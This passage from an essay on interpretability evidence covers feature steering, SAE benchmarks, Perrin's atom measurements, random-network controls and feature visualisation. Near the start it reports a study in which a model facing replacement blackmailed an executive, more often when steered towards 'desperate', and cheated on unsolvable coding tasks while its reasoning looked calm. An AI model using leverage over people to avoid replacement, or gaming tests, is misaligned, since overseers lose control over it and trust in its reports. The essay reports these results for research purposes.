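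Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) went further by steering what a model does as well as what it talks about. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character felt that emotion, and used the model's activations on these stories to calculate a direction for each emotion. They then had an early version of the model handle email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair.

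| Steering | Share of trials in which the model resorted to blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

These effects are large, and their opposite directions make sense given the labels. They are more informative than the bridge example because blackmail involves more than using words related to desperation. Steering towards "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning remained composed.

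The study is also closer to Hacking's idea of a tool, because the researchers identified the directions from stories and then used them to investigate why the model sometimes blackmails people. But the label remains less certain than the causal effect. Stories about desperate people also tend to involve urgency, high stakes and a lack of good options, and a direction that represented any of these might encourage blackmail too. The effect of "anger" was less straightforward. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. That result makes sense in hindsight, but it would have been hard to predict.

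The experiments concern representations of emotion and their influence on behaviour. A model could have both whether or not it feels anything, so the results don't imply that Claude has feelings.

### When a coffee feature responds to coffins

In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues tried to find out how typical the published examples of steering are by repeating Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by another language model.

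The basic effect was easy to reproduce. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and at a steering strength of 2 it chose coffee. At a strength of −2, it avoided naming coffee when prompted for the Brazilian crop that is an important part of a Swedish breakfast. Steering also worked with more abstract features, such as one for regret and mourning that turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sorrowful one.

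Other features were much less reliable:

| Feature's label | Steering strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1 | Favourite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | Favourite sport is tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Favourite drink is coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | Favourite drink is tea, with coffee mentioned later |
| Effects of coffee on health | 8 | Tea again, and the grammar starts to break down |
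| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird is the American robin |

Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, while steering in late layers often did very little. Some features had no visible influence until the strength reached 10 or more. Ronge and colleagues also criticise an earlier Anthropic test, which found that strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's general abilities, because a feature with no effect would pass it too.

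The coffins in the title come from a feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee". It responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket".

Intervention worked as a test here, although Ronge and colleagues count this case as a failure of interpretation. Changing the feature had a consistent effect, which showed that its label was wrong. Similarly, a feature labeled "Morocco" turned out to affect words containing "mor". Both examples give good reason not to trust automatic labels, but neither gives much reason to doubt that the model uses the feature's direction.

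The tennis result is more awkward for this view, but it may be less significant than it looks. The researchers present selected examples, not a systematic measurement, and they kept the random seed fixed, so each example is only one of many continuations the model could have produced. A slight disturbance of any kind might be enough to switch a model from baseball to soccer. Testing this would require generating many continuations at each strength and comparing them with those produced by pushes of equal size in random directions. The study shows convincingly that failures are easy to find, but it can't establish how common they are.

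Ronge and colleagues conclude that developers should care most about whether they can reliably predict and control a model's output. They compare this to drug approval, where regulators rely on good evidence of a drug's effects even if nobody understands every pathway in the body. This priority may be right for safety, but a reliable steering effect would not by itself identify a feature, just as a drug trial does not identify the molecule's target.

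### AxBench and the choice of features

AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, measures steering systematically. A language model receives an ordinary instruction while researchers steer it towards some concept. A second model then gives the response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three scores:

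rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

The rating is zero if any score is zero. In *Steering LLMs?*, for example, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered a model with an alcohol feature and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and then added a warning about excessive drinking. It scored 1 for fluency, 2 for the instruction and 2 for the concept, which gives a rating of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

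SAEs did badly on this benchmark. Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best by a wide margin, and other simple methods also beat the SAE features. Many people saw this as a serious setback for SAEs, which had become popular partly because of demonstrations like the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that the fault lay largely in how researchers had chosen and labelled the features. AxBench had relied on existing labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they checked how well its activity matched each tag. A feature matched a tag well if it was active on most posts with the tag and on few without it. They discarded rare tags, as well as features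 that seemed unlikely to influence the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features.

With these changes, the features from several forums performed about as well as LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of extra weights. SAE steering still scored below prompting on the overall rating, but the gap mostly closed on the concept score alone. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random features with their existing labels, they got roughly the same poor results as AxBench.

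The overall rating is the right measure for someone who wants a useful product, and prompting remains the better choice for that purpose. The concept score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what a feature does. In one test, a model steered with a "China" feature was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and described the sights of Beijing. The response scored 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its overall rating was 0. It is rather good evidence about the feature, even though it is useless as an answer. Prompting cannot provide such evidence because it doesn't single out any variable inside the network.

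The scoring is imperfect even for concepts. A model steered with a "training" feature drew a house using the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and received a concept score of 0. Jørgensen and Hansen found several such cases, so the benchmark may understate how often steering works.

One of their findings is especially helpful to the interventionist. When they removed the step that screened features by their likely influence on the output, and so chose features only for when they were active, performance dropped only modestly. This suggests that a label that accurately describes when a feature is active was often also a good guide to what the feature does. But some features predict a concept well and still can't be used to steer the model towards it.

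The result applies only to carefully selected features, so it shows that some features in an SAE have the expected effects, but not that a typical one does. It may also not hold for every model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope, the same collection of SAEs in which Ronge and colleagues found their coffin features. Some of the fragility that Ronge and colleagues reported may therefore come from those particular SAEs, and repeating their tests on Gemma would be an easy way to check.

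## The view that several tests must agree and rule out rival explanations

The main reason to require several tests is that a false claim is unlikely to pass all of them if they have different weaknesses. The coffee feature that actually responded to the letters "coff" could easily have passed an inspection, because many words with those letters are about coffee, but an intervention exposed the mistake. The harmful-intent probe passed a prediction test, but that test could not show whether the model uses the probe's direction.

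In the earlier base-rate example, 10 correct descriptions and 99 incorrect ones passed a test that lets through 10% of incorrect descriptions. If two more tests are equally good and their errors are unrelated, only about one incorrect description passes all three. A description that passes all three has a 91% chance of being correct, compared with 9% after a single test. But if all three tests make the same errors, for example because they use the same misleading film reviews, the chance stays at 9%.

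Agreement between tests also can't separate two descriptions that predict the same results. If the sentiment unit tracked star ratings instead, positive reviews would still activate it, it would still predict sentiment, and raising it would probably still produce praise. Researchers would need a case where the two descriptions predict different results, such as a review that praises a film warmly but gives it two stars. This view therefore requires tests whose results could differ if a rival explanation were true.

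### Atoms before Perrin

Scientists faced a similar problem with atoms. By 1890, atomic theory had explained why chemicals combine in fixed proportions and why gases expand when heated, but nobody had detected an individual atom. The Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach held that science should describe how observations depend on one another as concisely as possible. Because nobody can perceive an atom, he accepted atoms at most as an aid to thinking, like a formula that summarises data.

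The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered an alternative called energetics, in which energy is fundamental and chemists can do without atoms. Energetics also assumed hidden things. *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) points out that it treated energy as a real thing with two factors, capacity and intensity, and that its supporters had to introduce new kinds of energy for particular cases. Atomic theory had difficulties too, such as wrong predictions of how much heat some gases absorb.

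### How Perrin counted molecules

The French physicist Jean Perrin found his evidence in Brownian motion, the constant jittering of microscopic grains in a liquid. If a liquid consists of moving molecules, they should strike each grain unevenly and push it about. In *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, Perrin (1909) describes how Louis-Georges Gouy had already ruled out more ordinary causes. The motion continued at night in a basement in the country, so traffic was not shaking the liquid. It also continued when Gouy carefully evened out the temperature, and neighbouring grains moved independently, so currents were not carrying them. Reducing the light a thousandfold made no difference.

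Perrin then used the grains to measure Avogadro's number, which is the number of molecules in a standard chemical quantity, such as 32 grams of oxygen. One method was based on how air gets thinner with height. Gravity pulls molecules down while their motion spreads them out, so heavier molecules thin out over a shorter distance. Perrin assumed that grains in water behave the same way and counted them at different heights under a microscope.

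In one suspension, the number of grains halved about every 30 micrometres of height. Oxygen thins out by half over about 5 kilometres. The ratio is about 170 million, so a grain must weigh about 170 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Minus the weight of the water it displaced, a grain weighed about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams, so an oxygen molecule must weigh about 4.7 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen must contain about 6.8 × 10²³ molecules.

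Other phenomena allowed entirely different calculations. Perrin's book *Les Atomes* (1913) lists thirteen values, including these:

| Phenomenon | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| How grains thin out with height | 6.83 |
| How far grains wander | 6.88 |
| How much grains rotate | 6.5 |
| Colours of light from a hot body | 6.4 |
| Helium produced by radium | 6.4 |
| Blue of the sky | 6.0 |
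| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 |

Some of these tests could easily have failed. According to the *Einstein Papers*, the collected edition of Einstein's writings, earlier measurements of how far grains wander had contradicted his formula before Perrin's student Chaudesaigues found excellent agreement. Einstein had also derived a formula for the grains' rotation, but he told Perrin in 1909 that he had not thought anyone could measure it. Ostwald accepted atoms the same year, though Mach seems never to have fully accepted them.

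The table also shows that agreement can mislead. The values calculated from the grains' heights and from their wandering differ by less than 1%, but both are 13–14% above the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. Both calculations use the size of the grains, so an error in measuring it would affect both. The values from radium and the blue of the sky are closer to the modern value, and they were useful because they didn't depend on the grains.

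### What van Fraassen thinks Perrin achieved

Van Fraassen disputes the common view among philosophers that Perrin finally justified belief in atoms. He argues that Perrin can't have shown his theory to be true, or even empirically adequate, because it treated molecules as perfectly hard, perfectly elastic balls, and physicists already had evidence against this. In his view, Perrin gave the theory a way to connect its hidden quantities to measurements, which it had lacked.

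Van Fraassen takes his standard from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Measurements must, under some conditions, determine the value of each important quantity in a theory, and different ways of determining it must give the same result. The calculations may use the theory itself, as Perrin's did when he assumed that grains behave like very heavy molecules. The philosopher Clark Glymour added a requirement to prevent circularity, which is that the measurements could have refuted the hypothesis.

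The gas law PV = RT is a simple example. Suppose the constant R is unknown, and a gas has a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30 in some units. Then R is 0.2. If a second measurement gives a pressure of 3, a volume of 1 and a temperature of 15, R is again 0.2. If the second temperature had been 11 instead, R would have been 0.27, and no single value would have fitted both measurements.

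Realists reply that the agreement needs an explanation. Wesley Salmon argued that if molecules did not exist, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for such different experiments to give the same number of them. This is a stronger form of Putnam's no-miracles argument, because the fact that scientists keep only successful theories can't easily explain why unrelated experiments agree.

We can apply Weyl's standard to features without settling this dispute. If a model keeps a count of characters, researchers can estimate the count with a probe on the activations and also infer it from where the model breaks the line. The two estimates should match, but they could differ.

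### Underdetermination and structural realism

Evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits a rival theory equally well. For example, Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, but his laws predict the same motions whether the solar system is at rest in that space or moving through it at a constant speed. Measuring those motions therefore can't show which is true.

In other cases, a new kind of test can distinguish between rival explanations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet, because only one is magnetised. Similarly, more recordings of the rotated layer could never show whether its features are "car" and "cat" or their sum and difference, but finding that later neurons respond to cars alone might.

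Another response is to believe only what the rival descriptions have in common. Structural realists hold that science tells us about the relations between things rather than what those things are in themselves. Bertrand Russell developed this idea in the 1920s, and John Worrall revived it in 1989 to explain why so much of Fresnel's mathematics remained in use after physicists abandoned the ether. For the rotated layer, this would mean accepting that cars and cats move the activations in perpendicular directions, without deciding which pair of variables is the real one.

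The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that a claim about structure alone has almost no content, because any collection with enough members has relations of the required form. This is a serious problem for a theory of the whole physical world, but less so for a network, where researchers can specify which relations they mean, such as the distances between recorded activations.

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asked whether machine-learning researchers already think in this way. Culcu sorted five papers by whether they treat a network's parts as anything more than their relations to each other, and whether they treat structure as discovered or as imposed by the researcher. None counted as structural realist, and three treated representations as constructions that depend on the model. Culcu classified the papers alone, and most were general works on interpretability,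 so the result is weak evidence about researchers who study features. Culcu also suggested a test, which is more useful. If networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should learn similar ones.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers thousands of places, and if researchers test each one at the 5% level, about 50 in every 1,000 will appear to respond by chance. The usual correction for multiple comparisons removes these false responses.

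Maxime Méloux and colleagues produced an equivalent for neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They gave BERT, a language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 film reviews through it. Some of the main directions along which its activations varied were correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the 5% significance level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

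The authors acknowledge that a correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. The probe is harder to dismiss because it can tell many positive reviews from negative ones. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, and words like "awful" and "superb" reveal a lot about a review, so the probe is recovering information that was already in the text.

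Researchers should therefore compare a trained network with random ones, as well as with guessing. They make B copies of the network with new random weights, apply the same method to each, and count how many score at least as high as the trained network. If that number is k, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

This p-value is roughly the probability of such a good score if training made no difference. If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches it, p rises to 0.095. The method takes little compute for probes because the copies don't need training.

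Méloux and colleagues applied this test to sentiment probes on the trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 random copies. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies in any layer. BERT may still represent sentiment, but the accuracy of these probes is not evidence that it does, because they would probably have done about as well on a network that had learned nothing. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers.

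The choice of control also matters. In a test on place names, researchers kept the learned word vectors of the small model Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers that process them. The vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. This control separates what the later layers contribute from what the word vectors already contain.

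### Identifiability

A claim can beat every random network and still have rivals that do equally well. To deal with this, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Researchers have to specify three things:

1. The query distribution says which questions matter and how much weight each one gets. A question might be what the network will output if someone sets a certain neuron to 1.
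2. The class of admissible explanations might contain every possible direction, or every possible group of neurons.
3. The error measure D says how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

The expected error of an explanation e is then its average error over questions q drawn from the query distribution:

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, answer of e to q)]

Their smallest example is a network that receives a 0 or a 1 and copies it to two neurons, A and B. The network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. An explanation names the neurons that carry the answer and treats any others as permanently 0. Suppose both inputs are equally likely and there are three equally weighted questions: what the network outputs normally, when someone sets A to 1, and when someone sets B to 1.

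| Explanation | Error normally | Error with A set to 1 | Error with B set to 1 | L(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B only | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Both neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanations "A only", "B only" and "both neurons" all fit observations of the network perfectly, and more data of the same kind will never separate them. The interventions do separate them, because if "A only" were correct, setting B to 1 would have no effect, but it does have an effect whenever the input is 0.

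A task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest expected error, ignoring differences the researchers have agreed don't matter. If several explanations tie, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them. When one of the explanations is perfect, adding questions can remove rivals but never create them. It was obvious which questions to add in this example, but in a large network, finding interventions that separate the rivals is often the hardest part.

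Many mechanistic interpretability researchers are realists who think a network follows one particular algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for instance, call an explanation faithful when its steps, not just its outputs, match the network's. Méloux and colleagues argue that realists need identifiability as much as anyone, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm while the evidence fits several. This is right about what we can justifiably believe, though a network could follow one algorithm even if nobody could find out which. In the meantime, a realist can make a weaker claim. Even before the interventions, for example, the evidence showed that at least one of A and B carries the input.

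### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest or the one that explains the most. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that such qualities are explanatory virtues, meaning that an explanation with more of them is more likely to be true. Van Fraassen would disagree, at least about simplicity. The paper collects about a dozen virtues from four philosophical traditions, including accuracy, consistency, falsifiability and the use of general laws, and gives formulas for most of them. It treats simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary as especially important for choosing between explanations.

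An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity. Such an explanation is a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy is the probability it assigns to the data. The description "words for bad weather" may fail this test. If adding "at sea" would explain why the feature fired on "ferry", the gain in accuracy could easily outweigh the complexity of two extra words.

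Another virtue of an explanation is connecting observations that would otherwise look unrelated. Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of 1/2. If they were independent, the probability of seeing both would be 1/4. If the explanation implies that they always occur together, the probability is 1/2, and the explanation gains log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit for linking them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods neglect this virtue because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time.

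Even simplicity is hard to define, because different measures rank explanations differently. Suppose one SAE has 1,000 features and uses three of them to describe an activation, while another has a million and uses two. The second description contains fewer features, but it takes more bits. Identifying one feature takes about 10 bits if there are 1,000 and about 20 if there are a million, so the first description takes about 30 bits and the second about 40, not counting the bits needed to record the features' strengths.

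Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy. Running every possible input would also establish that accuracy, but this takes far too long for most networks. A good explanation shows which inputs the network treats alike, which allows a much shorter proof. If the explanation is poor, the short proof guarantees very little. Nobody yet knows how to make this work for large models.

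Méloux and colleagues accept that virtues can rule out some explanations but object that they don't always single one out. Judged only on the network's normal behaviour, "A only" and "B only" are equally simple and equally accurate, and swapping the two neurons changes nothing about the network, so no principle that treats the neurons alike can choose between them. Simplicity is also misleading here, because it favours both of these incomplete explanations over the correct one, "both neurons". The problem also occurs in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that studied the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Virtues are a reasonable guide to which explanation to test next, but only new evidence could have settled the case of A and B.

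### Six levels of claims about a feature

Researchers who say that a direction represents positive sentiment may mean very different things, and each meaning requires different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, which the right-hand column applies to the sentiment direction.

| Level | What researchers claim | Evidence for a sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry information about the feature | Some decoder predicts sentiment better than a guess made without the activations |
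| 2. Accessibility | A certain kind of decoder can read the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear decoder accounts for at least 90% of the variation in sentiment |
| 3. Identification | This is the feature's own direction | The data and stated assumptions leave no other direction, apart from differences of sign or scale |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves as before when its activations are rebuilt from sentiment and the other features |
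| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour by the claimed route | Raising the value makes reviews more favourable, and blocking the route removes the effect |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of new changes | It correctly predicts what happens inside the model and in its output under changes that nobody used to develop it |

Level 3 is harder to reach than it looks. Researchers might look for the sentiment direction by comparing pairs of reviews in which the positive one is always about a comedy and the negative one is always about a horror film. The direction they find may then mix sentiment with genre. More pairs of the same kind won't separate the two, so the researchers need pairs in which the sentiment changes and the genre stays the same.

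Level 4 is unusual because researchers can't test it on one direction alone. They have to rebuild the whole list of activations, so the result also depends on all the other features.

Shi and colleagues don't assume that success at one level guarantees success at the levels below it. A decoder can read a feature accurately even if researchers can't identify the feature's direction, and a reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour even if the model produces that behaviour by a different computation. The levels are most useful for noticing when someone makes one claim but has evidence for a different one.

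Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with three rungs described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first is association, such as a correlation between a direction and positive reviews. The second is intervention, such as steering the direction and measuring the average effect. The third is counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Roughly, levels 1 and 2 require associations, levels 4 and 5 require interventions, and level 6 also involves counterfactuals. Level 3 doesn't fit neatly because it depends as much on assumptions as on the type of evidence.

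Joshi and colleagues think researchers often use evidence from one rung to support claims that belong on a higher one. For example, a written description that predicts when a feature fires is evidence of an association, but people commonly take it to show which concept the feature stands for. Researchers who study networks do have an advantage on the third rung, because they can run the same review through the model again with one value changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different drug. Rerunning the model shows what it would have done with that review, but not with others.

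### Stating the assumptions

Every step from a test result to a claim about a feature relies on assumptions, which researchers seldom list. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that papers routinely disclose them, as econometrics papers do. Researchers would say whether their claim is causal, explain how the evidence is supposed to single out the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption were false.

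Researchers who use patching, for instance, assume that the change doesn't activate some other route to the same output. Those who attribute behaviour to an SAE feature assume that the SAE has found the network's own features and that these don't break down into simpler ones. Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification". A good score shows that an explanation fits, but ruling out other explanations depends on the assumptions.

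A disclosure for the sentiment direction could be short. The researchers might say that their claim is causal and relies on steering, and that they assume steering affects the output only through sentiment. They could test this assumption by checking whether steering also changes the length or topic of reviews. If it did, they could still say that steering makes reviews more favourable, but not that sentiment is the reason.

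Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, three did so with some caveats, and only two clearly distinguished the issues. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. That result adds very little, because a section on assumptions would normally be in the body of a paper.

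The requirement to test at least one assumption is the most valuable part of the proposal, because a disclosed assumption can still be false and authors could easily copy a standard list from one paper to the next.

### A character count that passed several tests

The study of line breaks by Gurnee and colleagues comes closest to meeting this standard. In their main example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text with lines of up to 50 characters. The last line already has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model starts a new line. When the researchers changed the text so that the next word was "tin", the model continued on the same line.

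Part of the evidence is visual. When plotted, the average activations for each count form a curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The researchers also found this curve using the weights of probes and the directions of learned features. All three methods showed the same odd pattern of similarity, in which neighbouring counts had similar directions, more distant counts had opposed ones, and still more distant counts were slightly similar again. Simulated points packed into six dimensions, with each attracted to its neighbours and repelled by the rest, produced the same pattern. The agreement among these results resembles that among Perrin's values, although the first three methods all used activations from the same model.

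The researchers initially saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could not tell them apart by inspecting examples. Each feature's role became clear only when the researchers tested it on text they had wrapped at known widths.

The ablation and patching results supported this account, and the researchers compared the ablation with erasing the same number of random dimensions. They also worked out how the model uses the count. Attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, rotate the curve for the current count until it nearly lines up with a similar curve for the line's width. The match is closest when the line is almost full. One such head doesn't provide enough detail, because its output is similar with 5 and 17 characters left. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

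The researchers also predicted the effect of an input unrelated to the original task. They had found that in files recording changes to computer code, the counting heads sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead of the last line break. If the account was right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disturb the count, much as arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks to a person. The researchers inserted it into the aluminium text without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

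A rival explanation is that any strange characters would confuse the model. The researchers checked this by inserting 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely continuation. The few with a large effect mostly came from computer code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disturb the prediction more. This is good evidence at level 6, because the researchers had derived the effect from their account of the mechanism and then tested an obvious alternative.

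The researchers still don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit. Their simple geometric rule for whether the next word fits had an AUC of 0.91 on real text, so it misses part of what the model does.

Even this much agreement doesn't settle what the model's features are. The researchers can describe the count as ten overlapping features or as one position on a curve, and regard these as two views of the same object. They prefer the curve because it simplifies the calculation. A structural realist would say that the evidence supports what the two descriptions share, which is the order of the counts, the distances between them and the way the heads rotate them.

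## Whether being understandable to people is sufficient or necessary

Readability is sufficient if we should accept a feature as soon as people can say clearly what it means, and necessary if we should wait until they can. Someone could hold either view without the other. Which view is right affects which features we should accept. For example, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but this justifies accepting most of those jobs only if readability is sufficient.

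In most experiments on sufficiency, researchers set up a case where an explanation can't be right, or can't reflect anything the network has learned, and check whether it still looks convincing.

### Two early warnings

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of a photograph that most influenced a network's answer. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Maps of what the network had learned should have changed greatly, but those from some popular methods hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing the edges in the photograph. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird", even when it depends little on what the network learned.

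In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar illusion in the language model BERT. They looked for a common theme in the sentences that most activated a neuron, and often found a clear one. When they used a different body of text, the same neuron could have a different and equally clear theme. Any one collection of text covers only a small part of what a language model can represent, so the top examples may have something in common because of the collection rather than the neuron.

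### Networks that produce false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built networks with misleading feature visualisations. They relied on the fact that an image grown from noise looks nothing like a photograph. Suppose that neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. The researchers train a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and then combine all three in a new neuron, A:

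A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Here k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F, which means the neuron detects feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The method therefore produces an image of a doughnut.

The researchers put circuits like this one throughout the last layer of InceptionV1 and could then make the visualisations show anything they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used a simpler method on another image classifier, ResNet-50, adding units that stay inactive unless activations rise well above what photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and the accuracy did not change.

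Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such circuits, so the researchers also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same neurons as photographs of cats. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations produced by visualisations were no more similar to those produced by photographs of the same class than the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers may not matter much, because a drawing of a cat also has different textures from a photograph. Differences in the middle layers are a more serious problem because those layers respond to parts of objects.

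Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Suppose we know which images activate a neuron most and least, and that those activations are 1 and 0. If we know nothing else, our safest prediction for a third image is 0.5, which could be wrong by as much as 0.5. For every neuron that fits the two known images, another fits them equally well but responds very differently to other images. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help. But the proof is about the worst case, and real neurons may be much easier to predict.

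### How much people learn from visualisations

Experiments with people give a better idea of the typical case. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski (2020) showed participants reference images for a unit in an image network, then asked them which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

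| Type of reference image | Accuracy with a full set | Accuracy with a single image |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 65% |
| Photograph | 92% | 73% |

The synthetic images clearly helped, but the photographs, which were meant only as a baseline, helped more. People were also faster and more confident with photographs, and both experts and lay people did better with them.

A rough idea was often enough, as it was with the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, so an accuracy of 82% doesn't mean that people had the right label 82% of the time. Someone who mistook a fur detector for a dog detector would usually choose correctly.

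Roland Zimmermann and colleagues set a more demanding task in 2021. They covered one of two patches of a photograph and asked people which patch mattered more to the unit's activation. People were right about 60% of the time without visualisations and about two-thirds of the time with synthetic images, and photographs helped about as much. Both kinds of image therefore gave people only a little extra insight into what causes a unit to respond.

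In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses about units in nine vision models. People did not find units easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data. None of the newer models did better than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. Repeating this test on Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 would be useful because it measures whether strangers can use a neuron's apparent meaning, not whether an expert finds it clear.

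Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. The human experiments support this advice, because the pictures are informative enough to suggest a good hypothesis but not accurate enough to justify accepting it without another test.

### Readable features in random transformers

The comparison with random networks, which undermined the sentiment probes on BERT, is also a good test of readability. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on both the original and the random models, and sampled 100 features from each SAE.

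They scored written descriptions of these features with a variant of the detection test, in which a language model judges whether a feature fired on the marked tokens. In many settings, the descriptions of features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random list of numbers, so "ferry" had different numbers every time it appeared. In this control, the scores fell to around the level of guessing.

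The control suggests that the readable features come from the text, as did the information that the sentiment probes found. Even in a transformer with random weights, "ferry" normally enters as the same list of numbers each time, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to it. The label "ferry" is correct, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything about ferries.

In the trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens than in the random ones, where they usually responded to only one or a few. Readability is therefore better evidence of learning when a feature's meaning is more abstract. A feature that responds to requests for help, however people phrase them, is much harder to explain without training than one that responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find such features in trained models, and conclude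 only that average description scores don't show whether they have.

### SAEs that stay close to their random start

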